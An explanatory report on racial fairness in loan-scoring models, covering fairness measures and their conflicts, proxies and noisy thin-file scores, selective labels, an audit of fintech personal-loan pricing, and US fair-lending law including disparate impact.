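# Racial fairness in models that predict whether a borrower can afford a loan, and what it costs in accuracy

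## What does a lending model predict, and how is its fairness measured?

A lending model uses statistics to estimate, from an applicant's financial details, how likely that person is to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these models to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and what interest to charge. In the 1950s and 1960s, American lenders relied instead on the judgment of individual loan officers, and some had written policies that plainly disadvantaged women and minorities (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, 2022). Congress responded in 1974 with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction.

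A lending model can approve one racial group far more often than another even when the applicants' race is not among its inputs. A lender can narrow the gap by imposing a fairness constraint, which limits a measured difference between groups, but the constraint may reduce accuracy or profit. How much it reduces them depends on what the model predicts and which difference the lender measures.

### From application to price

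Suppose someone asks to borrow $1,000 for a year. The lender collects facts about them, such as their income, their debts and how they handled earlier loans. Modellers call these facts features. A model fitted to the records of past borrowers turns the features into a score. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) writes this score as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X repays (y = 1) rather than defaults (y = 0). If this applicant's score is 0.85, their estimated risk of default is 15%.

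The lender picks a cut-off, written τ, and approves everyone who scores above it. The cut-off depends largely on how much the lender earns when a borrower repays and loses when a borrower defaults. Suppose it lends $1,000 at a maximum interest rate of 25%, so that it earns $250 if the borrower repays and loses the full $1,000 if the borrower defaults. It then breaks even at one default for every four repayments. That is a 20% risk of default, or a cut-off of 0.80. Real lenders recover part of their bad debts and pay for their own funds, which makes the calculation longer but doesn't change its logic. The applicant's score of 0.85 is above the cut-off, so the lender approves the loan.

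The lender then uses the same score to set the interest rate. The break-even rate is about 17.6% for a 15% risk of default (0.15 divided by 0.85) and about 5.3% for a 5% risk. Two approved applicants can therefore pay very different amounts, and a fairness measure based only on approvals does not capture that difference. Higher interest also raises the risk of default, because it makes instalments larger and harder to meet.

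### Affordability, default and approval

Most lending models predict default, which is failure to repay a loan as agreed. They do so because lenders already record every missed payment. Once a lender defines default (for instance, as three missed instalments within two years), it can use those records to label each past borrower as having defaulted or not.

A loan is affordable if the borrower can meet the repayments from their income without hardship, which is different from whether they default. Suppose two borrowers pay every instalment, one out of salary and the other by running up a credit card and falling behind on the rent. Both have the same repayment record with the lender. A default model trained on those records will count the second borrower as a success and give similar applicants good scores.

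In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, which has applied to consumer credit since November 2018, requires lenders to consider both credit risk, the risk that the customer will not pay on time, and "affordability risk", the risk to the customer of being unable to repay on acceptable terms. Under these terms, the customer must be able to pay each instalment when it is due, from income or savings, without borrowing to do so, missing any other payment required by contract or statute, or significantly damaging their finances. The lender usually has to estimate the customer's income and unavoidable spending, and generally cannot rely on the customer's statement of income without supporting evidence.

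In *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2018), the FCA said it wanted firms to ask whether a customer could repay affordably as well as whether the customer would repay. The two questions usually have the same answer, and FCA guidance treats a high likelihood of missed payments as a possible sign of high affordability risk. But the regulator worried mainly about cases where the answers differ, when a loan looks profitable for the lender but may be unaffordable for the consumer, as the law firm Burges Salmon explained in *Consumer credit FCA consultation targets creditworthiness assessments*. There may be many such loans. The Centre for Responsible Credit's *In the Balance* used Bank of England survey data and found that lenders had extended more credit to over a million households that already could not afford the essentials. We can't tell from this figure how many of those households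 later defaulted, but loans to any that kept paying would count as good in a default model.

US mortgage rules also require a judgement about the borrower's means. The CFPB's *Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling* (2024), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, forbids a lender to make a covered home loan without a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower will be able to repay it. Unless an exception applies, the lender must consider eight things:

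- income or assets
- employment status, if the lender is relying on wages
- the monthly payment on the loan
- payments on any other loan taken out at the same time against the same home
- property taxes, insurance and similar costs
- existing debts, alimony and child support
- the ratio of debts to income, or the income left after debts
- credit history

Credit history, on which conventional credit scores are based, is one of the eight items. The list does not include the value of the home, because the CFPB excludes it from the borrower's assets. A lender would therefore break the rule by lending to someone whose income could not cover the payments, even if foreclosure would recover the full amount. The FCA similarly bars consumer credit lenders from counting a guarantee or other security when they consider affordability risk.

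Credit cards and some other open-ended credit have a separate US ability-to-pay requirement, according to the law firm Orrick's (2026) report on a CFPB statement that June. US and UK regulators are reconsidering their mortgage rules. The CFPB listed its ability-to-repay requirements for possible change, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). In March 2026, the president had already ordered the bureau to consider tailoring those requirements for smaller banks, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues RFI on TRID rule, rescission and reverse mortgages* (2026). In the UK, the FCA opened its *Mortgage rule review* (2026) because it was concerned that the standards adopted after the 2008 financial crisis may have shut out some creditworthy borrowers.

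A model can also predict a third thing, the lender's past decision, which people easily confuse with the other two. A model trained on approvals and refusals learns how lenders decided, including any bad decisions, and learns nothing directly about who could repay. Researchers often use such models because of the data available. US mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and the resulting data record the lender's decision but not what the borrower later paid.

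Training on default avoids that problem, but the training data leave out everyone the lender refused, because a lender sees repayment only from people it approved. Kozodoi and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this selection leads models to overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups and perpetuates existing unfairness. Past approvals are the outcome an approval model learns to predict, but they also affect a default model by determining which borrowers it learns from.

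### The measures, on one table

In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The table shows what would happen if every applicant received a loan, and which applicants the model approves.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 700 |
| Would repay, and approved | 700 | 525 |
| Would default | 200 | 300 |
| Would default, and approved | 60 | 75 |
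| **Approval rate** | 76% | 60% |
| **Approval rate among repayers** | 87.5% | 75% |
| **Approval rate among defaulters** | 30% | 25% |
| **Default rate among the approved** | 7.9% | 12.5% |

The simplest measures use the approval rate alone. Demographic parity means equal approval rates across groups. Here the rates are 76% and 60%, so the model fails it by 16 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. With B as the protected group, it is 60 / 76, or 0.79. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Kumar and colleagues connect this "80% rule" with employment discrimination cases, though writers on credit often use it too.

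Neither of these measures accounts for who would repay. Group B has more defaulters, which might explain part of the gap. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The gap is then smaller, with 87.5% approved in A and 75% in B. The model rejects 100 of A's 800 good borrowers and 175 of B's 700. Kumar and colleagues report that higher courts also generally expect a plaintiff to compare approval rates for *qualified* applicants. However, a court has to judge qualification from the evidence in the file, while equal opportunity depends on whether the applicant would actually have repaid.

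Equalized odds requires approval rates to match among people who would repay and, separately, among people who would default. The model also fails this second condition, though by a smaller margin, since it approves 30% of A's defaulters and 25% of B's. Kozodoi and colleagues, who call this criterion separation, prefer it for credit because both kinds of mistake hurt applicants. Wrongly refused applicants lose an opportunity, and wrongly approved ones end up with a debt they cannot pay and worse access to credit afterwards.

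A lender cannot fill in the whole table, because it learns outcomes only for the applicants it approves, 760 in A and 600 in B. It can calculate the AIR exactly, but any figure for equal opportunity or equalized odds either relies on an estimate of how the 640 refused applicants would have behaved or omits them without disclosure.

The table also shows the danger of training a model on past approvals. If the table described a human lender's decisions and a model learned to copy them perfectly, the model would score 100% accuracy when tested against those decisions. It would also reject the same 175 good borrowers in B and produce the same AIR of 0.79.

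A model's scores are calibrated if, among people given the same predicted risk, the share who default matches the prediction in every group. Of those rated at 15%, for example, about 15% of A and 15% of B default. Calibrated scores can still produce different default rates among approved applicants, so the gap in the last row of the table, 7.9% against 12.5%, does not show that the model is miscalibrated. Suppose 540 of A's approved applicants have a predicted risk of 5% and 220 have a risk of 15%, while in B the numbers are 150 and 450. If every prediction is exactly right, A will have 60 defaults and B will have 75, as in the table. The cut-off and the meaning of the scores are the same for both groups, but a larger share of B's approved applicants have predicted risks close to the cut-off.

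The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of correct predictions, counting approved applicants who repay and refused applicants who would default. It is 84% in A, 75% in B and 79.5% overall. This measure makes bad models look better than they are, because a lender who approved all 2,000 applicants without assessing them would be right 75% of the time.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An exact AUC requires individual scores, but the table allows a rough version that treats "approve" and "refuse" as the only two scores and counts ties as half. This gives an AUC of 0.79 in A, 0.75 in B, and 0.5 for the lender who approves everyone. AUC depends only on ranking, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged,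 even though a well-calibrated model would then predict only half the actual default rate.

### Why the measures conflict

This table can support two opposite complaints, both based on correct numbers. One could argue that the model is too strict with B, since it rejects a quarter of B's good borrowers and only an eighth of A's. One could also argue that it is too lenient with B, since loans to B default more often.

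Resolving the first complaint would not resolve the second. Suppose the model approved 87.5% of B's repayers and 30% of B's defaulters, the same rates as in A, so that equalized odds held. B's approval rate would rise to about 70%, still below A's 76%, and the default rate among B's approved applicants would rise slightly, to 12.8%. B's approved pool would include a larger share of defaulters than A's because B's applicants did, and the model cannot fully distinguish defaulters from repayers.

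To reach demographic parity, the lender could approve 160 more people from B, for a total of 760. If those 160 are typical of the people the model had refused, 70 will repay and 90 will default, raising the default rate among B's approved borrowers to nearly 22%. Fewer would default if the model ranks applicants well. Still, Kozodoi and colleagues say the main problem with equal approval rates in credit is that when groups differ in ability to repay, one group ends up with more defaults, and a default can hurt a borrower more than a refusal. Even a perfect model would not achieve demographic parity here, because it would approve exactly the 800 repayers in A and the 700 in B, for an AIR of 0.875.

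*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that calibration generally conflicts with equal error rates. The first condition in its theorem is calibration within each group. The other two apply equalized odds to scores rather than decisions, by requiring both groups to have the same average score among people who default and the same average score among people who repay. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly.

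In the example, let x be the average predicted risk of people who default and y that of people who repay, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. If the model is calibrated, the average prediction for each group equals that group's true default rate, so 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 for A and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 for B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model must give every defaulter a risk of 100% and every repayer a risk of zero, which no lender's model does.

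When one group defaults more often than another, risk scores that match actual default rates must be higher on average for that group. An imperfect model cannot assign all of that extra risk to the people who will default, so it assigns some to people who would have repaid.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' default rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This holds however the scores are produced, whether by an algorithm or a loan officer. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly made no recommendation about which condition a lender should give up.

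None of these measures shows how a gap came about, which matters a good deal in law. Disparate treatment is discrimination based on race or a close proxy for it. A proxy is an input, such as a postcode, that carries information about race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB issued a new credit rule on this doctrine in May 2026, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted. An AIR of 0.79 is compatible with either, since a lender could produce it by subtracting points from every applicant in B or by applying the same income test to everyone.

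## How can a model that never sees race treat racial groups differently?

A model that does not take race as an input can still produce an adverse impact ratio of 0.79, because race is connected with many of the model's inputs and with the past lending that produced its training data. The remedy depends on the type of connection. A lender can replace a badly fitted model within months, but replacing the model cannot fill in ten years of missing credit history.

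### Income and wealth

Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose savings would cover three months of instalments. The rule is sensible because a borrower with savings can keep paying after losing a job. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have that much saved, the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is B's approval rate divided by A's, is 0.67, even though the lender applied the same test to everyone without considering race.

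Such gaps often have a long history. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) cites research on redlining, the federally sanctioned practice of marking certain neighbourhoods as bad places to lend. The descendants of redlining's victims have less wealth today than their peers.

Wealth also affects repayment in ways that an application form does not capture. Two applicants may each earn $45,000, owe $8,000 and have nothing saved. One has parents who could lend $2,000 for a car repair, and the other does not. Their risks of default differ, but a model that uses only the form will give them the same score.

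### Proxies

A lender can delete race from its data and still hold a good deal of information about it. Suppose one applicant in five belongs to group B, and a certain postcode is twice as common among B's applicants as among A's. An address there raises the odds that an applicant belongs to B from 1:4 (20%) to 2:4 (33%). Now suppose the applicant also has a prepaid phone and an old payday loan (a small, expensive loan due on the next payday), each twice as common in B. If the three facts are independent within each group, the odds rise to 8:4 (67%). If the lender deleted the postcode, the other two facts would still put the probability at 50%.

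Payday loans are a realistic example because, as Caro and colleagues note, their use is strongly correlated with belonging to a racial or ethnic minority. The test scores of an applicant's college are another example. The online lender Upstart once grouped colleges by average SAT score, and only 4% of historically Black colleges had an average in the top half of its groupings.

An input can carry information about race without changing anyone's score much, because a model fitted to predict default gives weight to that information only if the groups default at different rates after the model has accounted for everything else. The model estimates one combined effect for each input, which makes it hard to tell how much of that effect comes from race. For example, an old payday loan may predict default partly because people who take such loans are short of cash, and partly because they are more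 likely to belong to a group with less family wealth to fall back on.

A more powerful model can combine permitted inputs into a stand-in for race. It can also fit the relationship between an input and default more closely. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call the first effect triangulation and try to separate it from the second. They predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistical models and then with machine learning, and compared how the predictions changed for different racial and ethnic groups.

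A more flexible model can widen a racial gap just by fitting the data better, without inferring anything about race. Suppose the risk of default falls steeply as income rises from $20,000 to $40,000, and hardly at all after that. A traditional model that fits a straight line will understate the risk at the lowest incomes and overstate it in the middle. A flexible model corrects both errors. If group B has more applicants at the bottom and group A has more in the middle, the correction raises group B's predicted risk and lowers group A's.

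In the mortgage data, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. Fuster and colleagues attributed the wider gaps in interest rates mainly to flexibility, not triangulation, so deleting proxies would have left most of the change in place. When they calculated how lenders would act on the new predictions, the effects on approved borrowers' interest rates were strongly unequal, but machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get approved, according to their summary on VoxEU, a website for economic research. A lender that tracked only its AIR would therefore have recorded an improvement.

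### Thin files and noisy scores

A credit score summarises a credit file, the record of loans, cards and missed payments that a credit bureau keeps on each person. A thin file has few accounts or few years of history, so it gives little indication of how risky the borrower is. Someone who has held one credit card for a year, for example, may be a very safe borrower or a very risky one.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on a non-mortgage debt within two years. They used anonymised records from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, and linked them to marketing and property data. They classed applicants as minority or non-minority using BISG, which estimates race from surname and address.

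The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. It depended heavily on how many accounts a person had, at 0.72 for people with one or two and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. A serious past default also made the score less informative, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have one.

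A less accurate score can reduce a whole group's approvals, even though it is too high for some people and too low for others. Suppose true creditworthiness follows the same bell curve in groups A and B, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The lender wants to approve people above 55 but sees only a score, which equals the true value plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of 5 in A and 11 in B, which is 2.2 times as large, the ratio that Blattner and Nelson estimated between minority and non-minority mortgage applicants.

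A careful lender does not take a noisy score at face value. Its best estimate lies somewhere between the score and the average of 50. The weight on the score is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error:

- in A, 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80
- in B, 100 / (100 + 121) = 0.45

An applicant who scores 60 therefore gets an estimate of 58 in A and 54.5 in B, so the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. Overall it approves about 29% of A and 23% of B, for an AIR of 0.79, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. The lender only needs to know that thin files produce noisy scores, not anyone's race. If the cut-off were below the average, the effect would reverse, because pulling a weak applicant's estimate towards the average could then lift it above the cut-off.

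Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model could close the gap in accuracy between the two groups. They trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit files and three methods, from simple logistic regression to machine learning. Neither fitting a separate model for minority applicants nor reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally changed the gap much. Credit files seem to relate to default in much the same way in each group, so taking group into account does little to improve a model's predictions. The files of minority applicants contain less useful information.

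Differences in the contents of credit files explained 46% of the gap in AUC between minority and non-minority applicants. Most of the rest came from people with no past default, among whom a first default was harder to predict for minority applicants. Adding data on payday loans did not narrow the gap, though Blattner and Nelson had suspected that some minority borrowers were defaulting on payday loans that the main bureaus never recorded. They found some support for the idea that the gap arises because minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings. If that is right, part of the noise comes from borrowers' circumstances, and longer credit files would not remove it.

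To estimate the effect of less precise scores, the researchers modeled a mortgage lender that combines a noisy credit score with other information, much as in the example above. In their data, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's would raise their approval rate by 8 percentage points, about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from approving people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. For low-income applicants, the same change would add only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also reveal more loans that lenders should not have made.

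These figures depend on the assumptions that risk and noise follow bell curves and that lenders compete until they make no profit. The approval rates are also estimates, because Blattner and Nelson counted a refusal whenever a mortgage lender checked someone's credit and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, which would include people who changed their minds. The gap in AUC is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on any of the lender model's assumptions.

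### Unequal validity

A lender could assess group A with an accurate score and decide group B's applications by tossing a coin. If it approved half of each group, its AIR would be a perfect 1, yet creditworthy applicants in B would have only an even chance of a loan. Caro and colleagues use this example to argue that US fair lending enforcement is misdirected, or at least incomplete, because regulators and courts compare approval rates and prices but seldom ask whether the lender's assessment works equally well for each group.

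This second property, validity, is the strength of the link between a lender's decisions and how the loans turn out. Caro and colleagues measure it as the approval rate among applicants who would repay, so equal validity is the same as equal opportunity.

When validity is low, a lender wrongly refuses more applicants and makes more loans that end in default. A lender that equalised approval rates by approving more applicants from group B at random would improve its AIR but also make more loans that default.

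Data that narrows the validity gap can widen the approval gap. Caro and colleagues simulated a lender deciding whether to add a new source of data, such as bank account transactions, utility payments or payday borrowing. They created 81 hypothetical variables, which differed in how closely they tracked group membership and how well they predicted default in each group. Many of them narrowed the first gap but widened the second. A lender that wanted only to protect its AIR would reject those variables.

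They propose that regulators state how much they would let the approval gap widen for each point by which the validity gap narrows. Suppose a new variable widens the approval gap by 0.5 points and narrows the validity gap by 1.2 points. The variable passes if the regulator's limit is at least 0.42 points of widening per point of narrowing (0.5 divided by 1.2). The simulation uses invented data, so it shows that the conflict can arise but not how often real lenders face it. A regulator would also have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, as with any measure of equal opportunity.

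### Records of past treatment

A model uses repayment records as facts about borrowers, but those records also depend on how lenders and others treated the borrowers. Thin credit files are the clearest example. A person whom lenders refuse at 25 has less credit history at 30, which makes their score noisier and another refusal more likely. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", using economists' term for unemployment that persists after its original cause has gone.

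Past loan prices could also affect a model's predictions. In 2013 US authorities took action against Ally Financial, a car lender that let dealers add a mark-up to the interest rate it had set for each borrower's risk. Caro and colleagues report that Black borrowers paid on average 0.29 percentage points more in mark-up than white borrowers with similar base rates, and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.20 points more. Higher instalments are harder to meet, and a model trained on the resulting defaults would attribute them to the borrower.

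This mark-up was unfair to the people who paid it, but it must have caused very few defaults. On a five-year, $20,000 loan at 7%, an extra 0.29 points adds less than $3 to a monthly payment of $396. Past pricing is a more plausible source of bad records where it made loans much more expensive.

Mortgage prices have shown similar gaps. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied US home loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). These bodies bear most of the loss from a default, so lenders have little reason to charge equally risky borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly more than others of equivalent risk, over $450 million extra a year in total.

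Some of the lenders were fintechs, which take applications online and rely heavily on algorithms. Their gaps in interest rates were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approvals. Automation seems to have reduced discrimination more in approvals than in interest rates. An algorithm can overcharge a group without any data on race, for instance by quoting higher rates to people who are unlikely to shop around.

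Records from other companies, such as utility bills, raise the same problem. Lenders have begun to use these bills to assess people with little credit history, and a good payment record can help someone who has never had a credit card. But Black and other minority households fall behind on them more often, which Caro and colleagues say is arguably due to unreliable energy supply and poor infrastructure. If a household misses payments because a draughty building doubles its heating bill, the missed payments may correctly predict trouble with a loan, but using them also makes it harder for the household to borrow because its housing is bad.

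### Selective labels

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "labels" are the outcomes a model learns from, in this case repaid or defaulted.

Suppose 100 people with thin credit files applied to a bank for loans. A loan officer approved the 20 who brought a good reference from an employer, and one of them defaulted. Of the 80 she refused, 16 would have defaulted. The bank's database recorded the thin files but not the references. A model trained on it will estimate that applicants with thin files have a 5% risk of default, when the true figure for all 100 is 17%. If the bank then automates its lending and approves everyone with such a file, it will lose money, and about 17 out of every 100 of these borrowers will default.

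The error can also go the other way. If the officer had approved people with thin files only as a favour to existing customers in difficulty, the model would overstate the risk and the bank would refuse good applicants. A lender cannot tell which error it is making without evidence from outside the approved group.

Blattner and Nelson used two sources of evidence on how refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage. First, over 90% of mortgage applicants had some other loan or card, so a refused applicant's later record on a car loan, for example, could stand in for the missing mortgage record. They therefore used default on non-mortgage debt as their main outcome. Second, banks tend to lend more freely just before the periodic examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, in which regulators check whether banks serve their local communities. If a bank makes ten extra loans in that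 period and records three extra defaults, the applicants on the edge of refusal have a default rate of about 30%.

This method gave marginal default rates of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others on refinancing loans in low- and moderate-income areas. If banks had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the last ones approved should have been less likely to default than their non-minority counterparts, but their default rate was no lower. This is evidence against deliberate bias in those approvals. Noisy scores could still have kept good applicants out, even if banks applied the same standard to everyone.

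### An audit of 79,251 loans

A race-blind model can also favor Black applicants, and a recent audit found one that did so on average. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used data from a large US fintech platform on 79,251 unsecured three-year personal loans issued in 2019. The platform approved and priced loans automatically. The data included all the inputs to its risk model, which outside researchers almost never get, and each borrower's monthly repayments. The researchers estimated race with BISG and gender from first names.

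They compared the lender's returns on each group's loans, since default rates can differ between groups even when every risk estimate is right. A lender that prices risk accurately charges riskier borrowers enough extra to make up for their defaults, so its returns should be about equal across groups. A lower return on one group's loans means the lender charged that group too little for its risk, and a higher return means it charged too much.

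The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The default rates and average interest rates show how the racial gap arose:

| Group | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% |
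| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% |

Black borrowers paid 0.8 points more than white borrowers, but the extra did not cover the difference in defaults. They also paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers, who defaulted less often.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations. A lender that dislikes risk might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers were among the riskiest, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. Another possibility was that Black borrowers may have been better at shopping around and accepted only good deals. But the gaps remained when the researchers used a second set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

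The more likely cause was an error in the risk estimates. The platform would not share its own score, so the auditors built a race-blind and gender-blind model from the same inputs. Their model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but it clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. Among people the platform charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, which suggests that the platform's score also underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

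The auditors then added estimated race and gender as inputs. The new model was calibrated for every group they tested, but its AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, and the margins of error overlapped almost entirely.

Adding race to a model can make it much better calibrated for a small group while barely changing its AUC. Suppose 1,000 borrowers look identical to a race-blind model. Of the 100 who are Black, 15 default, and of the other 900, 108 default, or 12%. The blind model gives everyone the overall rate of 12.3%. A race-aware model gives the Black borrowers 15% and the rest 12%, so calibration improves a great deal for the smaller group. But moving a tenth of the borrowers up by a few points changes few of the rankings that AUC measures, so a lender that looked only at AUC would conclude that race made no difference. The small change in AUC also fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that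 separate models for minority applicants did little for accuracy.

Adding race and gender to the model would have lowered approvals by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by about 1 point for the other racial groups. It would also have raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8 points. Because race and gender were added together, these estimates do not isolate the effect of race. US fair lending law does not allow a lender to use a model with these inputs.

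### What the audit changes

When groups with the same recorded finances default at different rates, a lender using a race-blind model charges them all for the average risk. The group with the higher default rate pays less than its risk justifies, and the others pay slightly more. In this portfolio, leaving out race favoured Black borrowers as a group, while leaving out gender worked against women. Coots and colleagues cite other research that found credit scores underestimated risk for Black borrowers, so this platform may not be unusual. They could not establish why the recorded finances didn't capture all of the risk, but they suggest that one reason may be unequal access to informal help from family and friends, such as parents who can lend $2,000.

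This is consistent with the evidence on thin files, because a score can be too generous to a group on average and still too harsh on many of its members. Blattner and Nelson showed with simulations that when groups differ in underlying risk, noise alone can produce different default rates at the same score. A model that doesn't see race pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for all applicants, which makes a riskier group look safer than it is. It also makes a reliable borrower with a thin file harder to tell apart from riskier applicants. For a Black applicant who would certainly repay, the harm from the second effect may outweigh the benefit of the first.

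A generous estimate is not always good for the borrower, either. More than one in eight of the platform's loans to Black borrowers ended in default. Some of the borrowers who defaulted might have been better off if they had been refused, though the audit has no data on whether the loans were affordable.

The audit covers only one lender and one kind of loan, and its result runs in the opposite direction from the mortgage data, where Bartlett and colleagues found Black and Latino borrowers paying too much for their risk. It relies on estimates of borrowers' race, which may understate the true gaps. It also tests only pricing, so it cannot detect unfair refusals. If the platform had turned away Black applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans correctly, the returns would have looked fair. Because the platform withheld its own score, the evidence of miscalibration comes from a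 reconstruction and from the pattern of prices.

### Judging outcomes instead of inputs

Regulators have traditionally tried to keep race out of lending by checking a model's inputs. They confirm that race is absent, look for variables that act as proxies for it, and ask whether each remaining variable has a sensible connection with repayment. This worked reasonably well when a score used a dozen variables. Caro and colleagues argue that modern models are too complex for this approach, and Gillis made a similar argument in an earlier article, *The Input Fallacy*. The audit provides an example, a platform that excluded race, as the law requires, but whose prices still departed from risk in ways that differed by race.

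Coots and colleagues point out that their test of a lender's results needs only the borrowers' demographics and the payments in and out, so a regulator could run it without seeing the lender's algorithm. But it may take three years to learn whether a three-year loan was priced correctly, while a regulator can check a model's inputs before the first loan goes out. Robert Bartlett, one of the auditors, had earlier proposed an "input accountability test" with his co-authors on the mortgage research, arguing that scrutinizing inputs fits better with established anti-discrimination law.

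A regulator that evaluates models by their outcomes must also decide which outcome to use. On the platform's loans, the race-aware model would have brought returns across racial groups closer together and matched prices to risk more closely, but it would also have lowered Black applicants' approval rate and adverse impact ratio (AIR). Two such regulators could therefore disagree about whether the model is a correction or discrimination.

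## What does the law let lenders do with race?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from charging a Black applicant more than a white applicant with identical finances, even if a race-aware model like the one Coots and colleagues built would match prices to risk better. The law is much less settled for a race-blind model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.79, and it changed for most kinds of credit in July 2026.

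### Using race and recording it

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) at first banned discrimination only by sex and marital status, and Congress added race in 1976. The Act covers every kind of credit, from cards to business loans. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 separately bans racial discrimination in home loans, so mortgage lenders must comply with both laws.

Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, applies the ban directly to scoring models. A statistically sound model may use age, as long as it does not count old age against anyone. "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable", according to the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

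Regulation B also stops most lenders from asking about race, on the theory that a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race can't act on it. Mortgages are the main exception, and small-business lending is another. A May 2026 rule reduced the data that small-business lenders must collect, but they must still collect race and ethnicity, though not the detailed subcategories, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. A lender may also ask about race for a "self-test" of its compliance, but may not use the answers to judge creditworthiness. A card issuer that wants to know its adverse impact ratio usually has to estimate race with a method such as BISG.

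### The three-step test

Disparate impact can make a lender liable without any intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma or a test score for its better jobs. The requirements shut out Black workers disproportionately and had no shown connection with doing the work. Applied to lending, the test has three steps:

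1. The plaintiff shows that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) would also serve that need.

Regulation B's old commentary illustrated this with a minimum income for an overdraft. The minimum might exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep it if income at that level was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. Most credit models should also pass the second step, since predicting default is an obvious business need and a lender can show how well its model predicts it. A case against a model is therefore likely to depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

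Suppose a lender's model has an AUC of 0.700 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.79. The plaintiff's expert retrains it on the same data and gets an AUC of 0.695 and a ratio of 0.88. The lender wins if an alternative must be *equally effective*, because its own model ranks borrowers slightly better. If the alternative need only be *comparable*, the court has to decide whether 0.005 of AUC matters. The online lender Upstart and the outside monitor reviewing its models disagreed on this point.

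The legal texts differ too. Under Regulation B's old commentary, the test was whether the lender's need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, which favors the lender. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, asked in its 2013 rule only whether another practice could serve the lender's interests with less discriminatory effect, and it declined to add the words "equally effective". In 2020, under the first Trump administration, HUD added those words and also required that the alternative not impose materially greater costs. A federal court blocked the 2020 rule, and the Biden administration restored the 2013 version in 2023 (Nixon Peabody, *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026).

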